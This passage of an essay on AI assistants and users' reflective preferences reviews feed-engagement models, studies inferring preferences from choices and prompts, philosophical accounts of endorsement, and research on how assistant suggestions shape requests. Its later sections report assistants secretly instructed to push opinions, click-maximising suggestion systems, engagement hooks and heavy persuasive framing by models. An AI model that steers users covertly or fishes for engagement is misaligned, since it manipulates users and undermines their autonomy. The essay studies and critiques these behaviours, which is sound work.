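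In their model an impulsive self and a deliberate self share control of a user who is scrolling through a feed. Each item has an average value v to the deliberate self, who could otherwise spend the time on something worth W. After each item there is a chance q that the deliberate self still wants more. There is also a chance p that the item hooks the impulsive self, who then moves on to the next item without asking whether it is time to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the *moreishness* of the content. On average, a user who opens the app sees this many items:

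1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The value of the visit to the deliberate self is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each formula covers the part of the visit that the deliberate self wants, and the second covers the time when the user would like to leave but keeps scrolling. If v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9, the deliberate self stays interested for ten items on average, gaining half a unit from each, and loses one unit on every item after that.

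| Chance that an item hooks the user (p) | Items seen | Value of the visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 (five in six) | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

As the content becomes harder to stop consuming, use rises by half while its value to the user falls to zero. Past that point, the user's deliberate self, which can foresee a wasted evening, stops opening the app. In data that tracks only use, this would look like steady success followed by a sudden departure. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may be why some of the heaviest users announce that they are deleting their accounts.

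Longer visits can also be a good sign. If the platform kept p at zero and made its content interesting for 15 items instead of ten, the user would see 15 items and gain 7.5 units. The platform cannot distinguish this user from the one who gained nothing by the length of the visit alone. Moreish content can also be more enjoyable, so that use and value rise together, but only up to a point. These problems arise even though the platform in the model is trying to make users happy, because it measures happiness by use.

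Kleinberg and colleagues treat the deliberate self's preferences as the person's actual ones. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and a critic could object that a tired person sometimes needs an evening of idle scrolling. The model also leaves out learning and changes in the content during a visit. But it shows that a well-meaning designer with perfect usage data can still make users worse off.

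### What Twitter users said about their feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared use with stated preferences on Twitter, now called X. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to engage with them, and a browser extension collected the first ten it would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

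Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm's feed than with the chronological one. Participants rated the algorithm's tweets only slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of ratings around their average), and rated its political tweets lower than the chronological ones, by 0.18. The algorithm also picked angrier tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more tweets hostile to the other political side (by 0.24). Readers felt angrier after reading its selection, but also a little happier.

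These results fit the two-selves model for politics, where users themselves judged the algorithm's feed to be worse. But the algorithm's feed did slightly better overall, so the results don't suggest that engagement is worthless as a signal.

Milli and colleagues then used people's stated preferences to make a new feed, choosing the ten best-rated of the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, almost entirely because it removed tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. A feed built on stated preferences could therefore leave people hearing more from those who already agree with them. On reflection, users might defend that or be embarrassed by it, and a quick yes or no to each tweet doesn't show which.

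The new feed could draw on only about 20 tweets, half of which the algorithm had picked, so civil tweets from opponents may have been scarce. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets by choosing the less hostile one, hostility fell sharply without an increase in tweets from the reader's own side. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study covered only one point in time. Over time, people follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, so the algorithm had partly shaped even the chronological feed.

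### Thirteen choices against a written prompt

A new assistant often has only a user's instructions and a few past decisions to learn from, while a feed can draw on thousands of clicks. Ellis and Huang tested whether instructions or past decisions are more useful. Their 267 American participants chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them. They could look back at their choices while writing and had to spend at least a minute on the prompt. Later they chose from 13 new pairs. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict these new choices from the old ones, and another from the prompt. Participants had reason to take care over both their original choices and the prompt, because the agents' picks could determine their bonus.

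The agent with the old choices predicted 74% of the new ones, and the agent with the prompt predicted 71%. An agent that knew nothing about the person predicted 65%, since some lotteries are better in almost anyone's view. Two old choices were as useful as the prompt if they came from difficult pairs or from pairs designed to expose common inconsistencies. With two easy choices, the agent predicted only 68%, presumably because most people answer easy questions the same way.

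When Claude read a person's 13 choices and wrote the prompt, an agent using that prompt predicted 73% of the person's new choices, statistically no different from the agent that had the choices. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants' prompts. A written prompt can therefore hold the information needed for these predictions, but people seem to have had trouble putting into words what they had just done.

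Results varied widely from person to person. Choices worked better for 46% of participants and the prompt for 28%, with the rest tied. Much of this variation was related to a kind of inconsistency first described by the economist Maurice Allais. Someone may prefer a sure prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, yet prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. The second pair divides both chances in the first by four, so under standard theory the preference should stay the same. For participants who showed no such inconsistencies, the prompt did about as well as the choices. With each additional inconsistency, the prompt did 4.1 percentage points worse and the choices 2.6 points worse.

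Participants were poor judges of which method suited them. When they had to pick an agent to act for them and one was better, 56% picked it, which is not reliably different from chance. When an agent had both kinds of information and the two favored different lotteries, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed it 49% of the time. Two users with the same instructions and history could get different decisions depending on which assistant they use.

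Ellis and Huang score success by the choices people made later. This is a fair way to test whether an agent can imitate someone, but it doesn't show what the person would endorse. Suppose a participant writes "always take the higher average payout" and then takes a sure prize over a gamble that pays more on average. Ellis and Huang would count this as a failure of the prompt. On reflection, the participant might say that the prompt was right and the choice was a lapse, or that the prompt was a slogan they never believed. It is hard to guess which, since Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which people disagreed about the rational answer to an Allais problem and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Ellis and Huang say that a person's true preferences may be unclear when statements and choices diverge, for example because of impatience.

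The test also favoured past choices because it used the same procedure both times. People often rank bets differently when they price them than when they choose between them, so an agent that had to name prices might have learned less from the 13 choices.

### Which feature of a choice matters

Predicting another lottery choice takes little understanding of why someone chose as they did, but an assistant that acts in new situations needs to understand more. For example, a patient might keep choosing doctors who take time to explain the treatment, all of whom happen to be family doctors. Going by these choices, an assistant asked to find the patient's next doctor could look for someone who takes time to explain or for another family doctor.

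*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used this example to introduce a test of nine language models. Each model saw 5, 20 or 40 choices in which a user always picked the option with the same moral value and surface feature. For instance, the user might always prefer an AI tool that avoided harm and used formal language over one that stressed fairness and used informal language. The model then had to predict the user's choice when the combinations were reversed, so that the tool that avoided harm now used informal language.

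The models followed the value in only 30% of cases and the surface feature in the rest. More examples made no difference, and larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones. In a follow-up experiment, telling the models to follow the underlying value raised the rate to 33%, while asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%, apparently because they focused on the surface features in their reasoning. The models followed the value of tradition about half the time, but fidelity and self-improvement much less often.

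The other 70% are not simply errors, because the examples fit both explanations perfectly and do not show that the user cared more about avoiding harm than about formal language. The test measures what a model assumes when the evidence does not settle the question, and Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that a prediction based on the value is not always the reasonable one. In ordinary life, values and surface features sometimes point to different choices, which gives an assistant more evidence. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may behave differently.

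Still, consistently favouring surface features is a poor default for an assistant that chooses doctors. The models did much better when the researchers told them which values were involved, so they could apply a value once they knew it. A patient who says "I want someone who explains things" may therefore tell the assistant something it would not have worked out from 40 past appointments.

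## What it means to endorse a preference on reflection

Anyone who uses a person's choices and statements as evidence needs some idea of what they are evidence of. Philosophers have tried to define a person's considered preferences in terms of either how the person's desires fit together or what the person would want if they knew more.

### Wanting to want something

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) that people differ from other animals in having desires about their own desires. A *first-order desire* is a desire to do something, such as smoke a cigarette. A *second-order desire* is a desire to have, or to be rid of, a first-order desire. Frankfurt calls the desire that moves someone to act their *will*. He is most interested in *second-order volitions*, in which a person wants a particular desire to be their will. He imagines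 a doctor who treats drug addicts and would like to feel their craving in order to understand them. The doctor has a second-order desire but not a second-order volition, because he wants to feel the craving without wanting it to move him to act.

Frankfurt then compares three addicts. One hates the craving and wants the desire to quit to prevail, but takes the drug anyway. Another is happy with the addiction and would try to restore the craving if it faded. The third is a *wanton*, described in Sider's *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* as someone who doesn't care which desires move them. All three take the same drug, so an observer who saw only their behaviour could not tell them apart.

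A user who wants to send a resignation letter after a bad day could be in a similar position to any of the three. One such user may have put up with too much for years and want, for once, to act on the urge to leave. Another may know that they flare up after bad days and wish these moods influenced them less. By Frankfurt's standard, only the first endorses the request.

It is less clear why second-order desires should be decisive. A person can have conflicting second-order desires too, and appealing to third-order desires only repeats the problem. Frankfurt later answered that what matters is whether a person identifies *wholeheartedly* with some of their desires rather than others. Scanlon, reviewing 25 years of Frankfurt's articles, noticed that their topic had changed from a person's ownership of their desires to an ideal of psychic health. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising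 the importance of preference change*, add that a weak preference about one's preferences should not automatically override a strong ordinary one. For example, someone who vaguely wishes they cared less about money may still care about it a great deal, and with good reason.

A wholehearted preference can also rest on a mistake. The user may identify completely with the wish to leave while wrongly believing that they will keep this year's bonus.

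### What a person would want with full information

Full-information accounts respond to mistakes of that kind by holding that what is good for a person depends on what they would want if they knew the relevant facts. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart but would not benefit from it because, unknown to her, the two are incompatible and the marriage is doomed.

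Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. Suppose the user dreads unemployment because of a parent's stories about a decade when jobs were scarcer. If some of the dread faded after the user went over their savings and the local vacancies several times, Brandt would call the part that faded irrational.

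Asking what an informed person would want for themselves doesn't quite work. In an essay on these theories, Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author who posts as crazy88 describe someone who wants to go to the cinema. This person would benefit from looking up when the film starts, but a fully informed version of them would already know, so they wouldn't want to look it up. Peter Railton's 1986 account avoids the problem by asking what the informed self would want the actual self to want. In his best-known example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. An informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids.

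David Lewis combined this idea with Frankfurt's in 1989. According to Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it, and something is a value if we would be disposed to value it after imagining it as fully as possible. On this account, the user would have to picture an ordinary Tuesday in June without the job, down to what they would do after breakfast, and then see whether they wanted to want that.

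These accounts are attractive because they allow people to be wrong about their own good without letting anyone else's goals determine what it is. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* states the underlying intuition that the ends by which we judge a person's life should not be completely alien to the person's own.

### Trouble with the ideal adviser

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel argues that the approach is unworkable. Muehlhauser and crazy88 divide his case into four objections. The first is that a person's outlook changes with time, so their informed selves at different times may give conflicting advice. Picking one self seems arbitrary, and combining their advice requires a rule for weighing one against another.

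Sobel also questions whether anyone could become fully informed. He thinks that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one can make a person unable to experience another without bias. After ten years of freelancing, the user might find an office stifling, but after ten more years in the office, they might find freelancing reckless. Sobel's best remedy is to have the adviser live each life in turn, erase the memory of each before the next begins, and restore all the memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a life is very different from living it, so the adviser might judge it badly, and the process might drive the adviser mad. Finally, an adviser used to a far richer existence might see the ordinary person's limited life as we would see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better off dead.

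Connie Rosati raised a related worry in 1995. Learning so much would change a person's character as well as their knowledge, and the order in which they learned things would affect how each new fact struck them. The resulting adviser could be a stranger to the actual person, who would need some reason to listen. David Velleman had objected to Brandt in 1988 that the same fact can be presented vividly in different ways, with different effects on what people want. For example, the user could learn about the risks of having no salary from a table of their monthly spending or from a film about someone who lost their flat.

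Muehlhauser and crazy88 ask whether these objections also defeat a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. They suggest simulating many versions of a person, developed from different starting points and along different paths, and having these versions vote and bargain. This provides a way to settle conflicts without anyone needing to live every life. Their suggestion doesn't address the worry about an adviser who looks down on ordinary life, and someone still has to decide which versions get a vote.

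Their more useful point is that such a theory can fail as a definition of a person's good and still work as a method for finding out what is good for them. A definition has to give a clear answer in every case, so one bad case can refute it, but a method can be useful if it is right most of the time. For example, asking what the user would say after reading their contract is a sensible way to detect a mistake, even if there is no such thing as a fully informed user.

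Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that an informed self could not reasonably want the actual person to want something that person would have no rational basis for wanting. The informed self can therefore recommend only what it could support with information it could reliably convey. For example, it could tell someone considering freelance work how long their notice period is, but it could not convey ten years of freelance life in an evening.

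### Better off, as judged by themselves

Policymakers faced the same problem in practice. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein recommended *nudges*, which steer people by changing how options are presented without forbidding any of them. Putting fruit at the front of a cafeteria counter is one example. They wrote that a nudge should make people "better off, as judged by themselves".

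In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) admits that the phrase "as judged by themselves" leaves open whether to consult people before or after the nudge, and whether to use their actual judgment or an informed one. He thinks these choices rarely matter. A man who wants to take his heart medicine but forgets is glad of text messages from his doctor. A smoker who has tried to quit is glad of the grim pictures that finally put her off smoking. In such cases people approve of the nudge both before and after it. The nudge works like a satnav, finding a route to a goal they chose themselves.

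Researchers disagree about how many people want help with self-control. In an online survey by Sunstein, 70% of about 200 people said they had a self-control problem, large or small. Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, objects that this is a very low threshold, and that the question was itself a nudge because it began by saying that many people believe they have such a problem. He would rather see how many people use devices that restrain them. A British betting firm let its 2.7 million online customers temporarily lock themselves out of their accounts, and they locked about 3,000 accounts a week.

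### The inner rational agent

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) raise a more basic criticism in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They ask what Thaler and Sunstein could mean by a person's own judgment when that person's choices vary with the layout of a counter. *Nudge* describes bad decisions as ones that people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. The planner must then work out what the person would choose without those failings. Infante and colleagues call this *preference purification*, a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman.

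They argue that purification treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. It is meant to remove the shell and recover the preferences of the agent inside. But nobody has described the mental process by which such an agent would form its preferences, or shown that they would be any more stable than ordinary ones.

Their test case is a man called Joe, who is more likely to take cream cake if it is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes but also Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and knowledge of every published fact. There is little reason to think SuperReasoner would be unaffected by the cake's position. Noticing the nearest cake is not an error of reasoning, so removing errors need not remove the effect. If SuperReasoner's choice also varies with the layout, then purification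 has not produced a preference that the cafeteria could use to decide how to arrange the food.

A similar difficulty arises with prices. In a 1990 experiment, students given a coffee mug asked a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between the mug and money valued it at $3.12. The gap looks irrational, but it doesn't show which price is the mistake. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clear mistakes, such as buying electricity on an expensive tariff when a rival sells exactly the same product for less. But an apple and a Mars bar have no such objective ranking.

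The best reply is that purification requires only a person whose attitudes conflict, not an inner agent. Hausman gives the example of a woman who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges are bad for it, and regrets every binge soon afterwards. Her concern for her health and her belief about sugar conflict with her choice of cake over fruit. The smallest change that would make her attitudes consistent is to drop that choice. We can therefore say what she would prefer if she were consistent without supposing that she has an inner agent, just as we can say how a messy room would look if it were tidy.

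This answers the psychological objection, but it only helps when the person's other attitudes clearly outweigh the conflicting one. A user who has told friends for months that they must not quit before finding another job has given enough evidence to treat tonight's request as the exception. If the user wants security and freedom about equally, they could become consistent by dropping either, and which to drop is what they were trying to decide. The student with the mug could become consistent by valuing it at $3.12, $7.12 or anything in between. For this reason, *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* gives up purified preferences as the standard, since people construct preferences when they face a choice, and defends another way to judge whether they are choosing badly.

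### When the influence produces the approval

Sunstein illustrates the difficulty with two people who live in parallel worlds. Mary's employer enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover in one world and an expensive plan with generous cover in the other. In both, she likes her plan and doesn't want to switch. Thomas is seriously ill and unsure about an operation. In one world, his doctor recommends it, stressing what he could lose without it, and he agrees. In the other, the doctor advises against it, stressing what he could lose by having it, and he agrees again.

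Whichever way Mary and Thomas are steered, they will say that they are better off. Sunstein concludes that their approval can rule options out, since a plan that Mary hated would fail, but it can't decide between two plans that she would like. To decide between those, he sees no alternative to asking directly which one serves her welfare. He quotes the end of Orwell's *1984*, where a broken man has learned to love Big Brother, to show where this could lead. *Constructive Alignment* measures dissatisfaction on looking back, and Mary would score well on that measure in either world.

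Sugden thinks Sunstein concedes too much. Thomas approves of the operation while he sees it as his doctor described it. Shortly before surgery, he might read a medical website that presents the same facts the other way round and wish he had refused. His approval still depends on context, so we cannot use it to decide which context he should have chosen in. The objection is good where approval is fragile, and it suggests checking whether the approval lasts when the choice is described differently.

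Sometimes there is no single answer to what a person would endorse on reflection, however the question is put. Paul (2014), in *Transformative Experience*, asks readers to imagine a single chance to become a modern vampire, who drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. All your friends and relatives have already done it and say it is the best thing that ever happened to them. They are sincere, and you would probably say the same afterwards, but you have to decide as a human, before you can judge it as they do. Having a first child is a more familiar case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that such an experience teaches people something they could not have learned otherwise and changes their core preferences. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that the "as judged by themselves" criterion has no unique answer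 for these decisions, because people might be happy either way. They think welfare might still settle some of these cases, despite serious doubts about whether such different lives can be compared.

In some cases, the later self's approval clearly should not count. In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky points out that he would think heroin a wonderful idea if he were addicted to it, and that this is no reason to give him any. He would rather judge possible futures by his present values, which include some concern for satisfying desires he does not yet have.

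That gives the present self a great deal of power. Derek Parfit explored the consequences in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) through the example of a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates. He means to give the land to the peasants but fears that he will grow conservative. He therefore signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later begs her to. In middle age, he begs her to revoke it. She may feel that she owes her loyalty to the young man who asked for the promise, and that the older man cannot release her from it. Many readers sympathize with her because the young man's ideals were generous. If a selfish young man had bound a kinder older one, most readers would probably sympathize with the older man.

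Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), treats a decision like this as one made on behalf of a person's past, present and future selves, and gives each some weight. No single self decides, but the weights still need a basis. A future self that a manipulator created would need a low weight, for reasons that have little to do with when it exists.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls this an *adaptive preference*, one that adjusts, without the person noticing, to what they can get. He contrasts it with *character planning*, in which people deliberately train themselves to want what is possible. Both may leave someone equally content, but only character planning is a choice. Elster also suggests a way to tell adaptation from learning. If the fox wanted the grapes again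 once he could reach them, he had only been adapting. Similarly, a user who has resigned and now says the office was unbearable might go back at once if offered the job again, which would suggest that their view was an adaptation.

### Three tests of one letter

These arguments suggest asking whether a person approved of a changed preference beforehand, whether they approve of it afterwards, and whether they would approve of how they came to hold it. Franklin and colleagues call views on the last question *preference-change preferences*. They cite the philosopher Ben Colburn's argument that covert influence undermines autonomy because it leaves people with preferences whose origin they cannot correctly understand.

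Here are four versions of the resignation. In each, the assistant drafts the letter and the user sends it.

| What happened | Approved before? | Approves after? | Approves of the process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user meant to stay until the assistant correctly pointed out a large payment for anyone leaving this month | No | Yes | Yes |
| The user had no view, and the assistant offered a letter because users tend to accept such offers. The user would have been just as glad to stay | No view | Yes | No |
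| The user planned the move carefully for a year, then found freelance work lonely | Yes | No | Yes |
| The user had long wanted to leave a job that was making them ill, and finally did so because the assistant exaggerated the manager's faults | Yes | Yes | No |

Relying on people's prior approval fails in the first version because it would hold them to whatever they thought before they learned anything, including their prejudices. In the second version, people had no prior view, so this test gives no answer, and they are the people most open to influence.

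Asking users afterwards whether they approve handles the payment correctly, but it also accepts the second version, where it would have accepted almost any suggestion. It counts the third user's request as a mistake, although that user could hardly have prepared better. The answer also comes too late to help anyone decide, so an assistant would have to predict the user's approval, and it could make its prediction come true by influencing the user further.

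The main advantage of the process test is that it is the only one the second version fails. But the third version passes, although it ended badly, and the fourth fails, although it got someone out of a harmful job. People also can't easily apply the test to themselves. Given the choice blindness experiments, the second user may well sincerely believe that resigning was their own idea. The test also requires a standpoint from which to judge the process. Someone who has come to rely on an assistant for every decision may approve of being steered by it, and that approval may be another result of the steering. Even the conditions that philosophers attach to ideal reflection, such as calm and plenty of time, are preferences about how to form preferences, as Franklin and colleagues point out. Some people feel that they know best what they want when they are emotional.

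### Norms for an assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against treating preferences as the target, because preferences change and depend on context. They propose that an assistant with broad tasks should follow the normative ideal of a good assistant, and that a narrower system should follow standards suited to its job. The people affected would negotiate these standards. We already judge professionals this way. For example, a good solicitor whose angry client tells them to sue a neighbour knows to mention the cost, without needing a theory of the client's true self.

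On this view, the second version of the resignation is wrong however the user later feels about it, because good assistants don't choose their suggestions by how readily people accept them. The standard can also be public and open to debate, which is difficult with a prediction about one person's idealized wishes.

The proposal has drawbacks. In the research brief *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) favours moving in this direction but says it means accepting some misalignment, since systems built for particular settings would not be meant to suit every setting. Communities would also have to work out and state their norms, and those with fewer resources for public deliberation may end up with worse ones. Even within one hospital, nurses may put more weight on holistic care and speaking up for patients, and doctors on accurate diagnosis.

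A standard for assistants would also have to cover users it doesn't suit. If most people agreed that a good assistant discourages resigning without another job, someone with unusually large savings or a high tolerance for risk could fairly ask why that should apply to them. Any answer would have to take into account what that person would endorse on reflection, so role norms reduce the need to judge reflective endorsement but don't remove it.

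### A working standard

For practical purposes, a user endorses a request on reflection if they would stand by it after learning the few facts most likely to change their mind and understanding how they actually came to want it. They would also have to stand by it if asked on another day and in different words.

This standard is a way of gathering evidence, not a definition of anyone's good. It requires only facts that someone could explain in the time available, which respects Shemmer's limit and avoids the problem of Sobel's overburdened adviser. The change of day and wording applies Sugden's point about Thomas and the website. The standard includes a true account of the preference's origins because people like the second user might well reconsider on learning why the assistant had offered a letter. Followers of Railton could accept the standard as a rough approximation to full information,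 and Infante and colleagues could accept it because it does not assume that a stable preference always exists. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could include it among the norms for a good assistant.

A user who wants to resign after a bad day could often find out whether they endorse the request on reflection by sleeping on it and reading their contract. But some users would be equally content to stay or leave, however they were asked, so the standard of reflective endorsement doesn't favor either choice. They are free to choose either, but if the assistant's suggestion decided the matter, its developer cannot cite their later contentment as proof that the suggestion was good for them.

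## How an assistant's suggestions become the user's requests

A user's request can begin as an unsolicited offer from the assistant. In the resignation example, the user complained about work and the assistant offered to draft a letter. The user then considered that one option instead of thinking of others, such as a transfer or a week's leave. The user could accept with a single word, but would have had to think of and describe any alternative. A system that later treated the user's yes as an instruction could easily mistake the idea for the user's own.

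Assistants make suggestions in several forms. An *inline completion* appears at the cursor while someone is typing, and the user can accept it with one keystroke. A *closing offer* comes at the end of a reply, as in "Shall I draft it?" A *clickable follow-up* is a button that sends a ready-made question or instruction as the user's next message. The most detailed experiments have used inline completions.

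### From reading a suggestion to adopting it

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written a short opinion piece on whether social media is good for society, using an AI assistant that the researchers had instructed to take one side. The interviewer replayed each session, paused it when a suggestion appeared, and asked what the writer had been thinking.

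Suggestions appeared when a writer stopped typing for a second or two, which is often when they are working out what to say next. Several participants said they stopped planning their own sentence and instead read the suggestion and decided whether they agreed with it. One described this as less effort than coming up with something. Another had meant to write mainly about the benefits of social media, but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Two others came to trust the assistant enough to accept sentences before reading to the end.

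After accepting a suggestion, participants often reworded it and added examples from their own lives, but they usually kept its main idea. They felt in control because they could reject or change anything, although they could not choose which ideas the assistant suggested. Even a rejected suggestion could influence the essay, because some participants who disagreed with the assistant ended up arguing with it.

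Bhat and colleagues also analysed logs of 1,291 writing sessions from an earlier experiment. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, partly because they spent time reading suggestions. If a writer had seen at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds of that topic appearing in the essay were about four times as high. The odds of it appearing in the parts that writers typed themselves were 1.65 times as high.

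Some of that link comes from the writers themselves, because the assistant continued whatever they had begun. Someone already writing about loneliness would have seen more suggestions about loneliness. But the experimenters assigned people to groups at random, so this can't explain why those with a critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than those with no assistant.

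If requests work in a similar way, a user who accepts an assistant's offer to write a resignation letter may then make it more personal, perhaps by adding a last working day and a quarrel with the manager last spring. The quarrel is real evidence about the job, but it is weaker evidence that the user wants to resign than if they had mentioned it before the offer. People look for such details once they have a letter to fill, and the same quarrel could have gone into a letter of complaint.

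### Experiments with biased assistants

The logs came from the experiment that began this line of research. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a post for a simulated online discussion about social media. A third wrote alone, a third had an assistant whose suggestions favoured social media, and a third had one whose suggestions criticised it. To keep the suggestions consistent with the assigned view even when the writer disagreed, the researchers always inserted a hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence.

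People who wrote alone argued that social media is good for society in 28% of their sentences and that it is bad in 38%. People who wrote with the favourable or the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue for the position it suggested. Laziness accounts for part of the difference, since the assistant had more influence on people who finished in under 160 seconds, but it still clearly influenced those who took four to six minutes. Only 11.5% of sentences came entirely from the assistant.

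In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The assistant changed what people wrote much more than what they said they believed. Among people whose opinion the assistant contradicted, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced, and only about 20% thought it had influenced their argument.

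*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two further experiments, with 2,582 people in all, on topics such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* in Science News, participants moved almost half a point towards the assistant's position on a five-point scale, and even people who accepted none of its suggestions shifted. Reading the suggestions as ordinary text influenced people less than receiving them while writing, so the arguments alone don't explain the whole effect. Warning people about the bias, either before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift.

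*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026), a much smaller study, found that people who saw a complete AI answer beside their own text wrote something closer to it in wording and sentiment. The effect of the complete answer is hard to separate from the effect of the task, because people received complete answers for an analytical task and only outlines for a creative one.

The large experiments used assistants with secret instructions to take one side, and they measured opinions soon after the writing. Ordinary assistants don't usually have such instructions, but they still choose which options to mention. An assistant that answers every complaint about work by offering a resignation letter pushes users toward quitting, whatever its developers intended.

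### What developers train suggestion systems to maximise

The choice of which follow-up to offer often depends on what people click. *From Clicks to Preference (2025)* describes a system that reads the conversation so far and writes three suggestions, s¹, s² and s³. Its target is

CTR(⟨s¹, s², s³⟩),

the click-through rate, or the probability that the user clicks at least one of the three. The developers show users some initial suggestions, record the clicks and train the system on them. The training resembles RLHF with clicks in place of ratings, since the reward model learns to tell clicked suggestions from unclicked ones, but it also includes a few extra rules for quality.

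*CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search (2025)* describes clicks as one of the most direct signals of what users prefer, but warns that raw click data are noisy and biased. It addresses this with a better model of click probability. Even a perfect estimate would show only that a suggestion seemed worth clicking compared with the others on the screen.

*Quality Over Clicks* (Sun, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), from a team at the shopping company Alibaba, makes a similar criticism, that a suggestion can attract clicks even though it is misleading or the assistant can't answer it. The team instead scores each suggestion on whether the assistant can answer it, whether it is factually sound and whether it adds anything to the conversation, and multiplies the three scores. In a live shopping assistant, this training method increased a measure of chat activity by 6.8% and orders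 by 8.5% compared with a simpler version.

These suggestions are probably more useful, but a high score doesn't mean the shopper would endorse the request. The system scores higher for adding details such as a brand or a budget, and lower for wording that no real user would type. Suppose a shopper asks for headphones and then clicks a suggestion for noise-cancelling headphones under $100. The conversation now includes a feature and a price limit that the shopper may never have considered, worded as if the shopper had asked for them. Every later recommendation may stay under $100, much as an arbitrary first number can anchor a series of prices.

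People don't follow every suggestion they see. In *WaLLM*, Eltigani, Bin Faisal and colleagues (2025) ran a general-purpose chatbot on WhatsApp and studied 96 of its users. Users had to press a button and wait to see follow-up suggestions, and they did this in only 4.3% of the cases where they could have. When they did, they picked at least one suggestion 64% of the time. Of the six suggestions, the two displayed by default accounted for 89% of picks, but the study did not check whether those two were better than the rest. Eltigani and colleagues contrast WaLLM with a WhatsApp chatbot for health workers in India, which let users open related questions directly from each reply. Most of the questions that chatbot received came from its suggestions.

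A closing offer is part of the assistant's reply, so a reward model scores it too. If raters tend to prefer replies that end with an offer, training will make such offers more common. *EUDAIMONIA (2026)*, a set of tests for undesirable behaviour in AI, includes one for "engagement hooks", which prolong a conversation or encourage return visits beyond what the user asked for. Examples are holding back information the assistant could give at once, and urging the user to try something and report back. An offer to draft a letter may just save the user from having to ask. It looks more like a hook if the user wanted to complain about a bad day and had not asked for help.

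The wording around an offer also matters. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, mostly about everyday questions from Reddit, and looked for 40 persuasive techniques. They found at least one in all but three of 7,657 replies. They counted logical argument, which good advice usually contains, so this result is less alarming than it sounds. Their result for framing, which presents facts so as to favour one conclusion, is more telling. It appeared in 34% of the models' replies, compared with about 5% of popular human replies to the same questions. In conversations about mental health, just over half of the models' replies contained encouragement. When an assistant spends several messages agreeing that the user deserves better, the user becomes more likely to accept its later offer to write the letter.

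### What a "yes" is worth as evidence

We can use illustrative numbers to work out how an offer affects the evidence. Suppose an assistant hears the complaint about work and thinks there is a 60% chance that the user would endorse resigning. Imagine 100 such users, of whom 60 would endorse it and 40 would not.

If the assistant makes no offer, suppose that half of the 60 ask for a resignation letter anyway, as do a tenth of the 40. That makes 30 requests from people who would endorse resigning and 4 from people who would not. The probability that a request is one the user would endorse is therefore

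30 / (30 + 4) = 88%.

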